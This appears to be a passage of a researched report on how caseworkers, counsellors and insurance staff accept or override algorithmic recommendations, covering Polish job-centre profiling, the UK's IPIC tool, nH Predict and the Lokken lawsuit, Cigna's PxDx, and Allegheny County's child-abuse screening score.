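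People in profile III were in practice shut out of most programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. In one job centre, counsellors saw them as rarely as twice a year, compared with up to once a week for people in profile II. They had no right of appeal, and some unemployed people did not know that they had a profile. The one advantage of profile III was free health insurance with no requirement to look for work. One counsellor welcomed the arrangement because it left her more time for people she could help.

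The profile was closest to a de facto decision when it excluded someone, and it left counsellors more discretion over everyone else. There was too little money to help all the people in profile II, so counsellors still had to choose among them. They could also give profile II's help to people in profile I, and job centres had a reason to do so because centres with better results received extra money for staff bonuses. A manager told the researchers that "you have to pick raisins and invest in them".

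### Why counsellors changed so few profiles

In 2015 the ministry told job-centre directors in a letter that counsellors had changed the recommended profile in 0.58% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite the letter in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, and AlgorithmWatch reports a share of just under one in 100. In later work the two researchers put the share below 4%, which fits the letter but would also allow for a considerable rise after 2015.

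According to the same letter, 49.3% of Polish counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Hardly any of them can have done so often. If they had the same caseloads as their colleagues, they changed about 1.2% of their profiles on average (0.58 / 0.493). Spain has published no equivalent figure.

Lack of time is one explanation. In 2014 there were an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Soon after the tool was introduced, one short-staffed job centre was interviewing 60 to 70 people a day, for about seven minutes each. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted no more than four minutes.

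A counsellor who wanted to change a profile also had to type a justification, but the typing alone probably cannot explain the low rate of changes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that she does 60 seven-minute interviews in a 480-minute day, which leaves her an hour for everything else. If she changed 5% of the profiles, as Spanish officers do with risk scores, and spent five minutes justifying each change, she would need 15 minutes a day. At the actual rate of 0.58%, she would change about one profile every three days. She has time to justify more changes than that, but such short interviews give her little chance to form a view of her own.

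Counsellors probably also accepted recommendations because they feared being questioned later about changing them. The software recorded every change, a warning highlighted in green reminded counsellors of this, and the ministry could inspect the changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later challenged a decision. Accepting a bad recommendation carried no comparable risk, because it left no entry to examine.

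The purpose of the reform also discouraged counsellors from changing profiles. The ministry had introduced the tool because it distrusted their judgement, but it also made them responsible for correcting the tool. Its handbook explained when they might change a profile, and gave the example of a "discrepancy between the attitude represented by the unemployed" and the person's answers. This example directed counsellors' suspicion at the unemployed person and would not have helped them recognise a case that the points system handled badly.

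None of these explanations requires the counsellors to have trusted the tool. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that the counsellors were critical of it but reluctant to override it, and attribute this partly to policy and to how job centres were organised (*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, 2022). Sztandar-Sztanderska later argues that earlier research on over-reliance focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected such conditions (*How Context Matters*, 2025). The kind of training that partly worked in Skitka's flight simulator would probably have done little for the Polish counsellors, who already doubted the tool.

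### Decisions hidden in the answers

Counsellors could also influence the profile before the software calculated it. In an invented case that uses the real scores, a man has 50 points from his other answers. He says he registered to get health insurance but would gladly take a job, and that he doubts he will find one without help. The counsellor has to choose one main reason for registering and one statement about his prospects.

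| | Stricter reading | More generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for registering | Health insurance: 4 points | Job offers: 0 points |
| Prospects of finding work | No chance, the job centre should find me work: 7 points | A chance, but I need support: 0 points |
| Total with the other 50 points | 61 | 50 |
| Recommended profile | III | II |

The counsellor could defend interpreting his case strictly, in which case he would lose access to most programmes, or generously enough for him to keep it. Either way, she can then accept the software's recommendation, and the records will show that she did not change it.

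Real interviews gave counsellors many opportunities to make such choices. The list of obstacles to work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although people often mentioned them. One counsellor recorded a homeless person's obstacle as "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and as poor "self-presentation" if it was hygiene. If someone was willing to commute for three hours a day, but only for a good wage, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as willingness. She might also skip a question because she thought she knew the answer.

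A counsellor could make these choices about how to record an answer without wanting a particular result, but some did aim for one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe one strategy for ensuring that a homeless person was placed in profile III whatever the score, and in their 2022 article they report that staff worked around the tool "without overtly correcting it". Niklas found that some counsellors adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected, while many others treated the profile the computer assigned as final.

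A low override rate in Poland therefore leaves out some human decisions. Their number is unknown because the software recorded changes to the profile, but not whether the answers fairly summarised what the person had said. These decisions were not necessarily better than the tool's. A counsellor who steered the answers could spare someone a bad recommendation or exclude someone on a hunch, and she did not have to write down a reason in either case. By making open disagreement burdensome, the ministry may have encouraged the kind of personal discretion it had set out to reduce, in a form it could not monitor.

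### Evaluation, court ruling and abolition

How often the tool was wrong is hard to say because nobody had defined a right answer. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses. One assumption, according to internal ministry papers, was the share of people in each profile. Officials adjusted the formula to put 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, and later changed the target to 15–70–15. Fixing these proportions may be a way to ration help, but it provides no evidence that a particular person belongs in a particular profile. Without such evidence, researchers can't calculate what share of the tool's wrong advice counsellors followed, or tell whether they relied on it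 too much.

Many of the people who had to use the tool disliked it. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, though not necessarily abolished. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives the 44% as a share of staff instead. The two measures differ because one reply from a job centre's director could stand for dozens of counsellors. Under either measure, an acceptance rate above 99% is hard to interpret as approval.

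The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in profile III, and so to lose access to help. The points may still have been right, since some of these groups may have more trouble finding work. But even a correct classification could harm them, because the system gave the least help to the people it classed as furthest from a job.

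The ministry refused to disclose the scoring rules, so the Panoptykon Foundation went to court and won in 2016. Publishing the rules helped unemployed people understand their profiles and allowed some of them to game the questions. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court on largely formal grounds, arguing that parliament, not the government, should have specified by statute which personal data the tool could use. The court agreed in 2018, in a ruling that did not depend on whether counsellors were exercising real judgement, and the government abolished profiling in 2019.

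### Britain's IPIC tool

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what its staff should do next with a migrant's case. Privacy International, a campaign group, has examined training materials that mention recommendations about the EU Settlement Scheme (which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay), the conditions of immigration bail, and deportation. The tool applies fixed rules to the department's records to include or exclude cases that meet certain conditions. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and staff receive them in order of priority. An official who works down the list therefore follows the tool's advice about whom to deal with first, even if she rejects some of the recommendations.

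As in Poland, rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. Privacy International reports that officials must give an explanation only if they reject a recommendation. It interprets the documents as showing that this pushes officials towards acceptance.

A simple calculation shows how strong such a push can be. Suppose an official has to choose between two actions and thinks that the tool's choice is wrong with probability *p*. Getting the case right is worth *B* minutes of her own time to her, and explaining a rejection takes *c* minutes. Accepting is then worth (1 − *p*)*B* to her and rejecting is worth *pB* − *c*, so she will reject the recommendation only if

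*p* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*B*)

If *B* is 20 and *c* is 5, she has to be more than 62.5% sure that the tool is wrong. If *B* is only 5, because she is tired or has a long queue, she has no reason to reject it even if she is certain it is wrong. Fear of an inspection has the same effect as a larger *c*. If she also had to spend five minutes explaining each acceptance, accepting and rejecting would be equally burdensome, and she would choose whichever she thought more likely to be right. But she would lose five minutes on every case she accepted, and if she accepted most of them she might just paste in the same sentence each time.

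Asking staff to explain why they rejected a recommendation helps managers see where the rules fail and discourages careless overrides like Carla's. It is unclear how much this helps, because the Home Office does not appear to have published any measure of IPIC's accuracy or of how often staff accept its recommendations.

In a dispute over a freedom of information request, the Home Office said that a member of staff considers every recommendation and can accept or reject it, and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". It added that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool" and "is not trained". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) quotes this account in its decision. The absence of targets removes one possible source of pressure on staff, but the quoted account does not address the unequal effort of accepting and rejecting recommendations, which could produce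 a high acceptance rate without any target.

The Home Office blacked out part of what it released to someone who had asked about IPIC's rules. The ICO accepted in *Home Office* (2024), a decision dated 11 November 2024, that the department could withhold the blacked-out material to protect the operation of immigration controls. Unlike outsiders in Poland, who could eventually check the points for every answer, those in Britain cannot fully check IPIC's rules.

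On 18 August 2025 Privacy International asked the ICO to act against IPIC and a second system, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). According to Computer Weekly, the 94-page submission claims that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* adds that migrants do not receive enough information about the tools to challenge them. The group bases its case on legal research, disclosed documents and evidence from migrants' lawyers. The documents can show how the Home Office designed the choice between accepting and rejecting a recommendation, but showing that officials accept recommendations without scrutiny would require records of how they handle them. No ruling on the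 complaint appears to be public, nor does any statement on whether the Home Office was still using IPIC in 2026.

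## Predicted lengths of stay in American health insurance

nH Predict forecasts how many days a patient will spend in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The American company naviHealth uses it to manage care for several health insurers, including UnitedHealthcare, which has the same parent company. The British tool IPIC recommends an action, whereas nH Predict gives only an estimate. A lawsuit in Minnesota turns on whether UnitedHealthcare let that estimate decide when it stopped paying.

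The patients are members of Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays these insurers a set amount for each member, so a shorter stay saves them money. UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth's services in July 2019, and a subsidiary of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020.

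### From the forecast to the last day of payment

nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of about six million other patients, according to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which draws on reporting by the health news site STAT. It also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. Optum, the UnitedHealth business that runs naviHealth, calls nH Predict a care-support tool and says it is not generative AI, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial* (Becker's Payer Issues). It is therefore presumably a statistical forecasting tool and not a language model, though its formula is not public.

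UnitedHealth's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the procedure, with sworn declarations from staff. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses nH Predict to help choose the date of the next review. By that date the coordinator collects the facility's records, and then either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Only the medical director, who is a doctor, can end payment. The patient then receives a notice and can appeal to an independent review organisation.

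In February 2026 naviHealth had about 1,500 coordinators reviewing stays and the equivalent of 122 full-time medical directors, who also ruled on admissions. UnitedHealth does not appear to have published how many cases a doctor decides in a day or how often payment ends on the predicted date, so there is no figure comparable to the 95% acceptance rate in Spain.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. He was so weak that he entered a nursing facility as a hospice resident, but after a month he began to improve. On 24 June his orthopaedic doctor allowed physiotherapy to start. UnitedHealthcare paid for his care from 1 July to 20 July and then stopped, saying that more days were "not medically necessary". His physiotherapist's notes recorded weakness and reduced mobility, and the plaintiffs allege that the company did not review them. The company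 rejected his appeal because he could feed himself and needed little help with hygiene and grooming. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month to keep him there until he died in July 2023.

The complaint does not give the number of days that nH Predict predicted for Lokken, so it does not show whether 20 July was the predicted date. The length of his stay also does not prove that the refusal was wrong. Medicare pays for a nursing facility only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can, in practice, get it only as an inpatient. Someone who cannot live at home because they need a year of help with washing and walking may still not qualify. Whether the refusal was wrong depends on whether Lokken needed daily skilled therapy on 21 July, as his physiotherapists apparently believed.

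The forecast can affect the outcome even if no doctor looks at it, because it sets the date of the first review. Suppose doctors wrongly end payment in 5% of the reviews of patients who still need care, and a woman needs 30 days of care. If the forecast is 28 days and her first review is on that day, her risk of losing payment too early is 5%. If the forecast is 14 days and the coordinator repeats the review every week, she has three reviews while she still needs care, on days 14, 21 and 28. If the errors are independent, her risk is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. The doctors are equally careful in both cases, but the shorter forecast leads to more reviews and so more chances to make a mistake.

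Until May 2023, nH Predict was also used in decisions about admission. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, swore that the procedure was to run an nH Predict report when referring a request to a medical director. UnitedHealth's lawyers write that the doctors "never relied on" the tool to refuse admission, and cite the same paragraph of her declaration. That paragraph covers when staff ran the reports and when they stopped, but not what the doctors did with them. The declaration by Andrea Vogler, who trains the medical directors, describes an individual review against Medicare's criteria and does not mention nH Predict.

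### How an estimate could become a limit

A forecast can be right on average and still be wrong for most of the people it covers. If nH Predict gives the median stay of similar patients, about half of them will need longer. This does no harm while staff use the forecast to arrange home care or order equipment, but it can harm the patients who need longer if staff have to keep stays close to the forecast.

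STAT reported in November 2023 that UnitedHealth had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. On a 17-day forecast, 1% is about four hours, which would leave no room for judgement if the target applied to each patient, and a little if it applied to a coordinator's whole caseload. A coordinator with 20 patients, each forecast to stay 17 days, could exceed the total of 340 days by 3.4 days. If one patient needed an extra two weeks, the other 19 would have to leave a total of 10.6 days early, or just over half a day each on average.

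The evidence for this kind of pressure varies in strength. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) recall an earlier investigation in which the subcommittee reviewed over 280,000 pages of internal records from the programme's three biggest insurers. They write cautiously, and of all three companies, that employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine-generated recommendations. The 1% target comes from STAT's investigation, which relied at least partly on staff accounts. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecasts, whatever the patient needed, but they cite STAT for this too, so the complaint is not an independent source.

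Optum denies that naviHealth makes adverse coverage decisions and says that qualified doctors decide what is medically necessary. UnitedHealth offered documents to show that it did not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approved or denied. It resisted handing over care coordinators' performance targets, arguing that they were irrelevant because coordinators cannot refuse anything.

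That argument leaves out the coordinator's part in the decision. If she approves more days, the doctor never sees the case. If she fears trouble for exceeding a target, she can refer the patient instead, and the doctor receives a case that a colleague has declined to approve. Even if the doctor decides it conscientiously and without seeing the forecast, some of these patients would never have faced a refusal if the coordinator had felt free to approve them. The plaintiffs allege a harsher form of the pressure on counsellors in Poland, who worried about having to defend a changed profile.

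Patients are poorly placed to notice any of this. According to the plaintiffs, UnitedHealth's staff refuse requests for nH Predict reports, saying the reports are proprietary. Optum says it shares the tool with providers and caregivers. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, asked after each denial which doctor had decided she no longer needed care, and she says the company would not tell her.

### What the Senate found about denial rates

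UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee also found that the denial rate for nursing facilities alone more than doubled in the two years after the purchase of naviHealth. A spokesperson for the insurer said the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored Medicare criteria that require closer scrutiny of post-hospital care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*.

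Patients clearly found it harder to get this care, but the rise is weak evidence about nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare had used naviHealth since July 2019, so the 2020 rate does not predate the tool. The overall percentages also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth does not use nH Predict, according to Druga. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's Payer Issues, reports that in June 2024 naviHealth refused 68% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals and 73% for long-term acute care hospitals, compared with 14% for nursing facilities. These hospitals provide more intensive care and the criteria differ, but naviHealth could evidently refuse most requests without a forecast.

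It is more useful to compare refusal rates before and after May 2023, when naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for admissions. UnitedHealthcare refused 12.6% of requests for nursing facilities in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. If the reports had been an important cause of refusals, the rate should have fallen, other things being equal. But UnitedHealthcare was planning at the end of 2022 to send more requests through naviHealth, which could have raised the rate, and a single month may not be typical. The comparison also doesn't cover decisions to end a stay. naviHealth still uses the tool for those, and no denial rate for them appears to be public.

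### The 97% reversal rate and the "90% error rate"

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, covers requests for admission to nursing facilities that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers handled in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. The contractor naviHealth handled half of all the requests and refused 14% of them. Insurers refused 11% of the requests they reviewed themselves, and other contractors refused 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed refusals, and UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its own.

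These percentages concern refused admissions, not stays cut short, and naviHealth had stopped using nH Predict for admissions a year earlier, so they don't measure the tool's accuracy. They are still strong evidence that something was wrong with the first review. Insurers might have reversed refusals simply because patients complained, or because the appeals brought new information. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* makes the first explanation less likely, because it found that the insurers reversed only 36% of appealed refusals for long-term acute care hospitals. New information may explain some of the reversals, and in those cases the first reviewer may have had no way to discover the error. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) reports that the insurers' advocates reacted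 sharply to the findings.

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base this on their belief that patients win more than 90% of appeals against denials. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. The table applies the plaintiffs' figures, and then the inspectors' figures for all 19 insurers, to 10,000 denials. It assumes that every appeal was decided correctly.

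| Of 10,000 refusals | Plaintiffs' figures | Inspectors' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,800 |
| Reversed (known to be wrong) | 18 | 1,710 |
| Upheld | 2 | 90 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,200 |
| Lowest possible error rate | 0.18% | 17.1% |
| Highest possible error rate | 99.98% | 99.1% |

The plaintiffs' figures are consistent with almost any true error rate. The rate would be close to 90% only if the 20 people who appealed had cases typical of the other 9,980, which there is little reason to expect. People may be more likely to appeal when the refusal is plainly wrong or when they have help. A hospital case worker filed the appeal for Darlene Buckner, another plaintiff, and won it the next day. The inspectors' figures provide a much more useful minimum, since they imply that at least one refusal in six was wrong.

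Even if the 90% figure were accurate, it would be an error rate for refusals, not for nH Predict. The calculation leaves out every patient whose care the insurer approved. It also treats the doctor's decision as the tool's, but the tool predicts length of stay, so its error should be measured in days.

Appeals against the end of a stay may also have quite different results from appeals about admission. By the complaint's own account, Kell and two other plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, made seven first-level appeals to independent reviewers between May 2023 and February 2024 and won one. Three plaintiffs are not a representative sample, and the reviewers may have been wrong. Clemens lost her appeal and went home in early January 2024, unable to walk without help. Three days later she fell, and within a week she was in an emergency room with a severe brain bleed.

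Winning an appeal doesn't always undo the harm of a refusal. Buckner had gone home by the time her appeal succeeded. She needed a new referral and entered the nursing facility five days after the refusal. Kell won her first appeal on 27 September 2023, but UnitedHealthcare had sent her a second refusal the day before.

An audit of a random sample would narrow the range of possible error rates. Suppose auditors draw 300 refusals at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and independent doctors judge each one from the file as it stood on the day of the refusal. If the doctors find 90 wrong, the error rate is about 30%, give or take five percentage points. Auditing some approvals too would show how often the insurer paid for care that patients did not need.

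To find out whether the forecast influenced the decisions, the auditors would also need the predicted length of stay, the dates of the reviews and whatever the doctor saw. They could then check whether, among patients with similar needs, payment ended sooner for those with shorter forecasts. UnitedHealth's lawyers say they offered the plaintiffs records for a random sample of class members and never received a reply.

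### *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Lokken's estate and other patients or their families are suing on behalf of everyone whom UnitedHealthcare refused benefits because of nH Predict. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith remain. UnitedHealthcare promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will consider whether the company kept that promise, not whether Lokken was entitled to more days. UnitedHealth could therefore win or lose regardless of whether the refusals were medically correct.

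On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on which documents the company must hand over. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) grants something in all seven categories, though Becker's Payer Issues counted only six as granted at least in part, and National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports the third and fifth as denied.

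| Category | UnitedHealth must produce | The court refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies and procedures | Policies and training for nursing facilities since 2017; documents discussing nH Predict | Other types of facility; compliance with general medical standards |
| 2. Development of nH Predict | Its design, aims and use; the people involved | Data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
| 3. Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on claims for care after hospital and on expected savings | The companies' value, revenue and profits |
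| 4. Investigations | Government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations |
| 5. Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| 6. Internal AI review board | Its reviews of nH Predict; its members' names | – |
| 7. Staff involved in refusals | Those involved for 300 class members; everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | A complete list of staff |

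The fifth category matters most to the question of over-reliance. If UnitedHealth set a 1% target or punished staff for missing it, these records should contain evidence of that. The plaintiffs will not see the source code, but they do not need it to learn whether managers expected staff to follow the forecast.

UnitedHealth could not meet the original deadline of 30 March, and the court gave it until 29 April, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports. In May the court moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on class certification to 14 September (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). At a hearing on 1 September it extended that deadline to 14 October and allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint. At that point the court had not certified a class or ruled on whether nH Predict had taken the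 place of doctors.

### Humana and Cigna

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky over nH Predict. The Senate report found that in 2022 Humana refused requests for care after a hospital stay at more than 16 times its overall refusal rate, compared with about three times at UnitedHealthcare. Humana's ratio may exaggerate how often it refused this care, because a low refusal rate for other requests also raises the ratio.

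Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the procedure on a bill matches one of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay, and sends mismatches to a doctor to refuse. It makes no forecast. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, so if the figure is right, the software's output was in effect the decision. The refusals may still have been right, since a simple rule may be correct in most routine cases. Cigna disputes the reporting and describes PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for common procedures. Patients have sued in California, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, and the case reached a motion for class certification in October 2026.

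### Rules that require a clinician's review

Medicare's rules require insurers to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, and a doctor or other suitable health professional must review any refusal on medical grounds. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but must reassess the patient before ending payment rather than rely on the prediction alone.

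California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's software must take into account the patient's own history and condition, and may not base its result solely on group data. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Federal law defeated most of the claims in *Lokken* and would probably also prevent either state from applying these rules to Medicare Advantage, but the rules can protect people with other kinds of insurance.

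A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim would have trouble showing that she reviewed it individually. The procedure UnitedHealth describes would be much harder to fault, because a doctor considers each refusal and the forecast only helps to set the date of the review. Neither state law sets a minimum time for a review or limits the number of cases a doctor may take in a day. A regulator would need the doctors' caseloads and the coordinators' targets to tell whether the doctors' judgement was independent.

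## Child-abuse hotlines: workers who overrule the score

Staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. In the tool's early years, they rejected between a fifth and a third of its strongest recommendations. By comparison, Spanish police officers change about 5% of their risk scores, and Polish counsellors changed fewer than 1% of profiles. The rates are not strictly comparable because the Allegheny figures cover only the families rated most at risk, though these are also the cases where workers have the most to fear from rejecting the advice.

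### From the phone call to the decision

When a teacher, relative or neighbour reports a concern, a call screener takes the details, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that a call and its paperwork take 25 to 35 minutes on average. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate the rest, which concern problems such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. These make up about four reports in five, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

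The records contain hundreds of items on each family, including earlier reports, criminal cases and mental health treatment. Screeners had little time to digest them and often relied mainly on what the caller alleged, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). A later review by the department (2024) found that before the tool, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

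In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses statistical prediction, not a language model, to condense the records into a score from 1 to 20. The first version, in use until November 2018, combined two models. One estimated the probability that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the probability that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did. The screener saw the highest score that any child in the family received from either model, so the displayed score averaged about 13, above the scale's midpoint of 10.5.

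If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still close the case, but had to document the reason. Investigating a family with a low score required no documented reason. As in Spain, it was easier to override the tool to give more protection than to give less.

A mistake can leave a child in danger without a visit or put a family through a needless investigation. Families would struggle to challenge either mistake because they and their lawyers may not know the score, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. The investigator who visits the home never sees the score either, but this prevents a problem that occurred in Spain, where judges relied on the score that the police had already used.

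### Wrong scores on the screen

A software fault created an unplanned test of whether staff followed wrong advice. Some database queries returned zero for families who had a history, so the displayed score was often too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the displayed scores and the staff's decisions. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including the 19 months before the tool was introduced.

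Workers used more than the displayed score to decide which families to investigate. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The additional visits seem to have been worthwhile, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. Some families should have had the mandatory label, but their displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. Workers still investigated them as often as families who had the label.

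Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families wrongly given a mandatory label, compared with 66% of all families with the label. The 66% includes the wrong labels, so the rate for correct ones must have been somewhat higher. Before the tool was introduced, staff had investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for the label, so a wrongly labeled family was about as likely to be investigated as a truly high-scoring family had been without the tool.

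Cheng and Chouldechova found the same imbalance after accounting for the allegation, the family's characteristics and the supervisor. An investigation was about 12 percentage points more likely when a score was too low than when the same score was correct. When a score was too high, the chance of an investigation fell by less than four points. They suggest staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

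Both studies compare decisions with the corrected score, not with what happened to the child. They also don't show that anyone recognised a wrong score. The correct history was still in the records, so a screener who read the file and ignored the score would have produced much the same pattern. But staff did not ignore the tool altogether. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of families whose corrected score qualified them for the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

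Screeners did not know about the fault, but they compensated for many of its effects. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by a different team (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), treats the displayed scores as correct from the end of 2017. By either date, individual overrides had protected some families for more than a year without leading to a repair.

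### What overrides did to racial gaps and accuracy

Cheng and colleagues studied decisions from January 2015 to May 2018 and compared them with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family with a corrected score of 15 or more. They counted a child as investigated unless staff had closed the report, which may be why their rates are higher than those of De-Arteaga and colleagues.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
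|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The score alone | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The score's gap is one of its largest at a cut-off of 15, but the workers' gap was smaller than the score's at every cut-off from 10 to 20. The workers overruled the score in both directions for both Black and white children, closing some reports that it would have sent for investigation and investigating some that it would have closed.

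The researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Many thought the score gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services and too little to the current allegation. One caseworker wanted to close a report that scored 20 because the child was already in custody, so a home investigation would serve no purpose. Another wanted to investigate a mother accused of withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, although the tool labelled the case low risk. Black families have more contact with public services on average, so a worker who discounts that history will tend to narrow the racial gap even without considering race. One supervisor said the narrower gap was an unintended outcome.

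Overriding a score changes one decision but not the family history used to calculate the score. A screener described a family whom the county had just investigated and found to be providing good care. An anonymous caller then made the same allegation, and the family's score was high again. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). It reports that the ACLU and the Justice Department worried that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities (HRDAG, 2023).

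Other policies changed at about the same time, so the table doesn't show that the tool itself narrowed the gap. In the county's second evaluation, by researchers at Stanford University, the gap in investigations fell by 32%, but the result was not statistically significant. According to the county, a separate analysis by Rittenhouse and colleagues found a 46% reduction, using reports that the tool did not affect as a comparison. These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because the score alone could produce a larger gap than the workers do and still help them narrow theirs, for example by reassuring them about low-risk Black families. A narrower gap is not always an improvement, because two groups may need different amounts of help.

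Decisions based on the score alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for the workers' decisions. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as right if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as right if neither happened.

The figures imply that workers departed from the cut-off for about 36% of children. Workers corrected the score for 15.8% of all children and introduced a mistake for 20.3%, which accounts for the 4.5-point loss. About 56% of the departures were mistakes, compared with the 51% expected from random overrides like Carla's. But some departures were not true overrides, because the tool gave no clear recommendation for scores of 10 to 14.

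The test can also count a good decision as a mistake. If an investigator gets a family the help it needs, the county may never remove the child and nobody may call again, so the test counts the visit as unnecessary. An investigation also makes removal more likely, so a decision to investigate can help produce the outcome that the test counts as confirming it. Several workers told the researchers that they wanted to know whether the child was safe now and were not trying to predict removal or another call.

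### A randomised trial in Colorado

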